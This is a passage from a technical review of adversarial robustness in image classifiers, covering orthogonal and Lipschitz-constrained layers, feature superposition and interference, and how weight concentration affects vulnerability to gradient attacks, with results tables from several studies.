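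LipNeXt also gives up convolution. It proves that a filter acting on a single channel, with stride 1 and the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. The network therefore shifts some channels sideways or up and down and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. For these single-channel filters, preserving distances is the same condition as having zero coherence, and it rules out every edge detector and blur.

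The largest versions of LipNeXt have between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks for perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 1. This is small for a photograph. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, such a perturbation changes each value by about two thirds of one step on the 0–255 scale. An attack that changed every value by 8 steps would have a norm of about 12.

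The main drawback of hard constraints is lower clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues write that earlier Lipschitz networks often underfit even CIFAR-100 and did much worse on ImageNet, and that making them larger helped little. LipNeXt improved clean accuracy as well, and it kept improving with size. The networks that Cisse and colleagues and Lin and colleagues trained with soft penalties did not lose clean accuracy, but they had no certificates.

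Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. *Orthogonium* (2025) presents a software library of orthogonal and other 1-Lipschitz layers and reports a slowdown of only about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet-scale tasks.

Even a network that never amplifies a perturbation can misclassify an attacked image. If the Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the gap between the two highest scores is 0.1, the certified radius is only 0.07. Brau and colleagues therefore stress that training must also widen the gaps. This would still be necessary with zero coherence in every layer, which limits how far a perturbation can move the scores but doesn't ensure a wide gap between them.

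### What overlap costs a Lipschitz layer

Exact orthogonality is not the only way to get a Lipschitz constant of 1. Hu and colleagues describe a layer by Prach and Lampert that rescales each filter according to how much it overlaps with the others. For filters dᵢ, it divides dᵢ by the square root of

tᵢ = Σⱼ |dᵢᵀdⱼ|,

where the sum includes the filter's inner product with itself. The argument that links coherence to the spectral norm also proves that the rescaled layer has a norm of at most 1.

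If the filters have unit length and are perpendicular, every tᵢ is 1 and the layer leaves them unchanged. If they overlap, the layer has to shrink them, and tᵢ can be as large as 1 + (m − 1)μ. Here overlap weakens the signal instead of increasing the error. A weaker signal can narrow the gaps between class scores and so make the certificates smaller.

Mutual coherence still doesn't predict the loss. For the three atoms 60 degrees apart in the earlier example, μ = ½ and each tᵢ is 2. The atoms' spectral norm is √1.5, which rescaling reduces to √0.75, or 0.87, so the layer shrinks every signal by 13%. With two perpendicular atoms, each included twice, μ = 1 and each tᵢ is also 2, but rescaling reduces the norm from √2 to 1, so the layer doesn't shrink any signal.

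Hu and colleagues report that layers of this type, and two related designs, become nearly orthogonal by the end of training even though nothing forces them to. This suggests that near-orthogonal filters are useful when the Lipschitz constant is fixed, but orthogonal layers are not always best. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) ranks six Lipschitz-bounded designs and places orthogonal layers in the middle on clean accuracy, with an average rank of 3.4. The Sandwich layer, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer without requiring its weight matrix to be orthogonal, did best, with an average rank of 2.0. Orthogonal layers also had average ranks between 3.3 and 3.5 for certified accuracy at four perturbation sizes, from 36/255 to 255/255.

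### Making only part of a network orthogonal

*Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2025) inserts a single block with an orthogonal convolution into a network that rates image quality. The attack on this network tries to raise an image's rating without visibly changing the image. Accuracy is the rank correlation between the network's ratings and human ratings.

| Position of the block | Rank correlation | Rating increase under attack |
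|---|---|---|
| No block | 0.926 | 0.409 |
| Before convolutional block 1 | 0.766 | 0.415 |
| Before convolutional block 2 | 0.793 | 0.508 |
| Before convolutional block 4 | 0.854 | 0.402 |
| Before convolutional block 6 | 0.923 | 0.289 |

The latest position reduced the attack's effect by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy, though it nearly tripled the time needed to rate the test images. Earlier positions lowered accuracy a lot and barely weakened the attack, or made the attack more effective.

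The product bound does not explain this pattern, because an orthogonal layer multiplies the bound by 1 regardless of its position. The block also contains pooling and an ordinary convolution that reduces the number of channels, and either could have weakened the attack in the late position or removed useful detail in the early ones. Adversarial training had a much larger effect, turning the attack's average increase into a decrease of 0.209, but it lowered the rank correlation to 0.855.

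The Muon optimiser makes the training updates orthogonal instead of the weights. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limits how large a layer's spectral norm can become. With the paper's weight decay of 0.0005, the limit is about 2,000 per layer, far too high for a useful product bound. The paper also acknowledges that Muon need not produce smaller spectral norms than stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. In adversarial training of a small residual network on CIFAR-10, the best Muon network scored 43.86% under max-norm attacks at ε = 8/255, compared with 45.81% for stochastic gradient descent and 39.64% for AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

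## Overlapping feature directions as a route for attacks

Orthogonality penalties act on a layer's filters, while research on how networks represent information focuses on features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a photograph shows fur. In the usual model, each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations, and the activations move along that direction when the feature is present. These directions can overlap, as filters can, and several recent studies examine whether attackers exploit the overlap.

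### Superposition and interference

A layer with n units has room for only n perpendicular directions. Superposition means that the layer represents more features than this, so some of their directions overlap. Suppose feature i has the unit-length direction vᵢ and the value aᵢ, so that the activations are h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. Reading out feature j along its own direction gives

vⱼᵀh = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ vⱼᵀvᵢ.

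The readout picks up every other active feature in proportion to its inner product with vⱼ. This is the same formula as for an atom's response to a signal, with features in place of atoms. The largest absolute inner product is the mutual coherence μ. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the interference is at most kμ if no more than k features are active and their values lie between −1 and 1.

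Natural inputs usually activate few features at once, and a ReLU can remove much of the resulting interference. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −½. If only one feature is active, the other two readouts are negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, and the network recovers the input exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an input with no active features.

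An attacker can choose unusual combinations of small feature changes whose interference adds up. For 100 unit-length features in 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between different features is at least 0.2, by the eigenvalue argument behind the Welch bound. Suppose one feature overlaps each of the other 99 by exactly 0.2. If one of those others is active with value 1, it adds 0.2 to the first feature's readout, which a small negative bias can suppress. Changing all 99 by only 0.05, each in the harmful direction, adds 0.99.

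The attacker's gain depends on all the overlaps together. If the feature values can change by a total Euclidean length of ε, the readout of feature j can change by at most

ε √(Σᵢ (vⱼᵀvᵢ)²),

where the sum includes the feature's inner product with itself. For 100 features that form a tight frame in 20 dimensions, the square root is √5, or 2.24. A feature with one exact duplicate and no other overlaps has a square root of only 1.41, although its dictionary has a coherence of 1.

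### Changing the overlap in toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions. When features are rarely active, such a network learns to store more of them, so the sparsity of the training data controls the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which between 10% and 100% of the features were active. They measured superposition as features per dimension, estimated by dividing the sum of the squared entries of W by the number of hidden units. The attack took one gradient step, with a length of 10% of the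 average input norm, to increase the reconstruction error.

Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped below this trend when the networks arranged their features in pairs that point in opposite directions. The inner product within such a pair is −1, so the dip occurred where μ has its maximum value of 1.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect, that of robustness on feature overlap. Training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs made networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. The mean off-diagonal interference in WᵀW, the matrix of inner products between feature directions, was about twice as high in non-robust networks as in robust ones. Clean inputs activated few overlapping features in either kind of network, while attacked inputs activated many in the non-robust network but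 not in the robust one.

This twofold difference does not measure mutual coherence, because a mean can halve while the most similar pair of columns stays the same. The entries of WᵀW also depend on the lengths of the columns, so shortening every column by 29% would halve every entry without changing any angle.

In the toy models, the effect of overlap also cannot be separated from the effect of weight size. The squared entries of a matrix have the same sum as its squared singular values, so the measure of features per dimension is also the mean squared singular value of W. A network with four features per dimension by this measure has a spectral norm of at least 2. Either the overlap or the larger spectral norm could explain why such a network is easier to attack. With unit-length features, the two must rise together once every dimension is in use.

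The amount of superposition also doesn't fully predict robustness. Many adversarially trained networks were more robust than ordinary ones with the same number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

In a real network the features are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis estimated them with sparse autoencoders. They compared four ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and three against attacks of increasing size. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and write that they have no other hypothesis to explain it.

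Adversarial training may instead reduce the number of dimensions the activations use, as it did in the fully connected network of Cisse and colleagues. Activations that vary in fewer dimensions should be easier to reconstruct, whether or not their features overlap less. Gorton and Lewis also acknowledge that they cannot change superposition directly in a real network, so this experiment cannot establish that superposition makes ResNet-18 vulnerable.

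Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase the number of features a network uses while making it more robust. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted effective features from each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally used features give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is only 1.18. Dividing F by the number of units gives the paper's measure of superposition.

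Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the number of effective features on simple tasks with capacity to spare, and reduced it on harder tasks or in smaller networks. They report this pattern for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Their result contradicts the simple claim that networks become robust by giving up superposition, but it may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's finding, since ImageNet is a hard task for a network as small as ResNet-18. The number of effective features also doesn't measure the angles between them, so a network could use more features and still reduce the overlaps that help an attacker most.

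### A classifier with a narrow bottleneck

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability, using an artificial classification task. Each input contains one or more numbers for every class, and the correct label is the class with the largest sum. The researchers can therefore recompute the correct label after any perturbation, and they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct label.

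The network compresses the input with a matrix Wₑ and then computes the score of each class c with a weight vector w_c. For a limited Euclidean length, the perturbation that most increases the score of class t relative to class s is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

If the class directions are perpendicular and have equal lengths, this perturbation changes only the inputs for s and t. If the directions overlap, it can also change the inputs for unrelated classes, and can then alter the scores without making t the class with the largest sum.

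Projected gradient descent found perturbations very close to those given by this formula, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement alone provides little evidence about overlap, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the score difference. A gradient attack should therefore follow it even if the class directions are perpendicular.

The controls are more informative. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size tested. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes left its inputs alone. They also varied the number of classes and the width of the bottleneck, and measured accuracy under attack:

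| Width of the bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but this cannot explain the whole pattern, because accuracy was higher with ten classes in five dimensions (87.2%) than with eight classes in two dimensions (11.1%).

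The arrangement of the overlaps also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. When the classes' inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations gave the classes a natural circular order, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

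### Image classifiers with the same bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then placed a bottleneck before the final layer of a vision transformer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean absolute cosine between class directions and the network's accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked images. The corruptions include blur, noise and weather effects, and the attack is projected gradient descent at ε = 2 on the 0–255 scale. The pattern correlation measures how well the overlaps predict an attack's effect on the scores of classes other than the original and the target.

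| Bottleneck dimensions | Mean overlap | Pattern correlation | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The pattern correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened in a ResNet-50. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, so poor accuracy in narrow networks does not explain the trend. The number of dimensions explains part of it. The class scores are linear functions of the bottleneck activations, so having only two dimensions limits how an attack can change the ten scores. Even a random movement that favours the target class has an average cosine of 0.64 with w_t − w_s in two dimensions, compared with 0.26 in ten.

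The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile with overlap as the main cause. The mean overlap falls to a fifth of its original value, but accuracy under attack rises by only 2.3 points and falls from 20% to 15% as a share of clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues argue that reduced capacity does not cause the vulnerability, because accuracy under attack is uniformly low while accuracy on corrupted images follows clean accuracy. By the same reasoning, overlap in the final layer cannot account for most of the vulnerability either. An attack can exploit any of the twelve transformer layers before the bottleneck, an option it did not have in the artificial task.

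Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They suggest that it may be the main cause when capacity is tight and a secondary one elsewhere. They also found that stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can have an effect similar to a bottleneck's. It reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations from 29 to 6, and the pattern correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79, which is a change in the pattern of attacks rather than in how often they succeed.

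### A few highly sensitive directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, attribute vulnerability to compressibility rather than overlap. Engineers often compress a network by removing whole units or by replacing a weight matrix with one of lower rank. This works best when a few units or singular values account for most of the weights' total size. Barsbey and colleagues find that the same concentration makes a network highly sensitive in a few directions.

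Take a 100 × 100 weight matrix whose squared entries sum to 100. If its singular values are all equal, each is 1 and the layer stretches no perturbation. If four equal singular values account for the whole sum, each is 5, and a perturbation in one of those four directions grows fivefold. For a matrix with k equal non-zero singular values and h units, Barsbey and colleagues' theorem reduces to

‖W‖₂ ≤ (√h / k) ‖W‖_F,

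where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm and ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example it allows a spectral norm of 25, although the norm can never exceed ‖W‖_F, which is 10. The theorem therefore captures the trend much better than the size of the effect.

The experiments support this mechanism. Barsbey and colleagues concentrated the singular values of an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units, while holding ‖W‖_F fixed. Attacks then aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions, the relative error in the hidden layer rose, and accuracy under attack fell. They also fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image classifier, on SVHN with a penalty that concentrated the weights in fewer units. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy under attack from 38.4% to 8.3%, but clean accuracy only from 88.9% to 87.5%. The same kind of concentration also reduced robustness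 in adversarially trained networks.

Another test compared the effects of concentrated weights and large weights in a fully connected network. Both made the network easier to attack with perturbations computed separately for each image, but only concentration made it more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which apply the same change to many images. This fits the idea that concentration creates sensitive directions that all the images share.

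Sparsity is not always harmful in these experiments. A penalty on individual weights could offset the damage from concentrating weight in a few units, but not when the weights had low rank. The sparse filters that Sulam and colleagues used to make the multi-layer model fit real signals are closer to sparsity in individual weights, because their zeros were individual entries.

### Overlap and sensitivity can come apart

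Barsbey and colleagues do not measure coherence, and their mechanism does not require filters to overlap. Four perpendicular filters of length 5 have a coherence of 0 but still stretch some perturbations fivefold. Low rank does force unit-length filters to overlap. Restricting 100 such filters to 20 dimensions raises the lowest possible coherence from 0 to 0.2 and the lowest possible spectral norm from 1 to 2.24. An experiment that changes only the rank therefore cannot show whether coherence or the spectral norm matters.

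Stevinson and colleagues argue that rank alone doesn't determine an attack. They compare two classifiers that each have three classes in a plane, with the first two class directions at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The third direction is (1, 1)/√2 in classifier A and (1, −1)/√2 in classifier B. The best perturbation for changing class 1 into class 2 leaves the third class's input unchanged in A but lowers it strongly in B.

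The same example shows that coherence doesn't determine an attack's strength. Both classifiers have μ = 0.71, the same mean absolute overlap and a spectral norm of 1.41. Yet a perturbation of length 1 can raise the score of class 2 relative to class 1 by up to 1.41 in A and up to 2 in B. The difference between the first two class directions is parallel to the most sensitive direction in B and perpendicular to it in A. Predicting an attack's strength requires the signs and positions of the overlaps, which can't be recovered from their maximum or mean absolute value.

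### From one layer to the next

Gorton and Lewis argue that interference compounds with depth, because features that an attack falsely activates in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can interfere again. This resembles the way errors accumulate in layered thresholding. They do not measure interference at successive layers, but they do count the active autoencoder features in ResNet-18 for clean and attacked images:

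| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Images attacked with projected gradient descent activate 12% more features than clean images at the first convolution and 2.8 times as many at the last stage. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this attack exploits interference that has built up over the layers. But for the weaker fast gradient sign method, the excess shrinks with depth, from 28% to 2%, so these counts do not show that interference automatically grows from layer to layer. An attack that pushes the final activations to extreme values could also activate many features without relying on overlap.

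Stevinson and colleagues report a preliminary comparison of the features that clean, noisy and attacked images activate in each layer of a larger vision transformer. They, too, compare which features are active and how strongly, but do not trace how overlap in one layer changes the error in the next. Shi and colleagues caution that their bounds on interference apply to a linear readout at one place in a network, and that extending them to several layers would require specifying the joint representation.

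The compressibility study by Barsbey and colleagues comes closest to linking layers mathematically. Its bound includes a term for how well the dominant output directions of one layer align with the dominant input directions of the next, given the units that the ReLU leaves active. Poor alignment can make the bound much smaller than the product of the spectral norms. In networks with two hidden layers, the full bound was about ten times too large but correlated closely (0.95) with the measured increase in loss under attack. As the singular values became more concentrated, the product of the spectral norms rose, but the alignment between layers showed no consistent trend.
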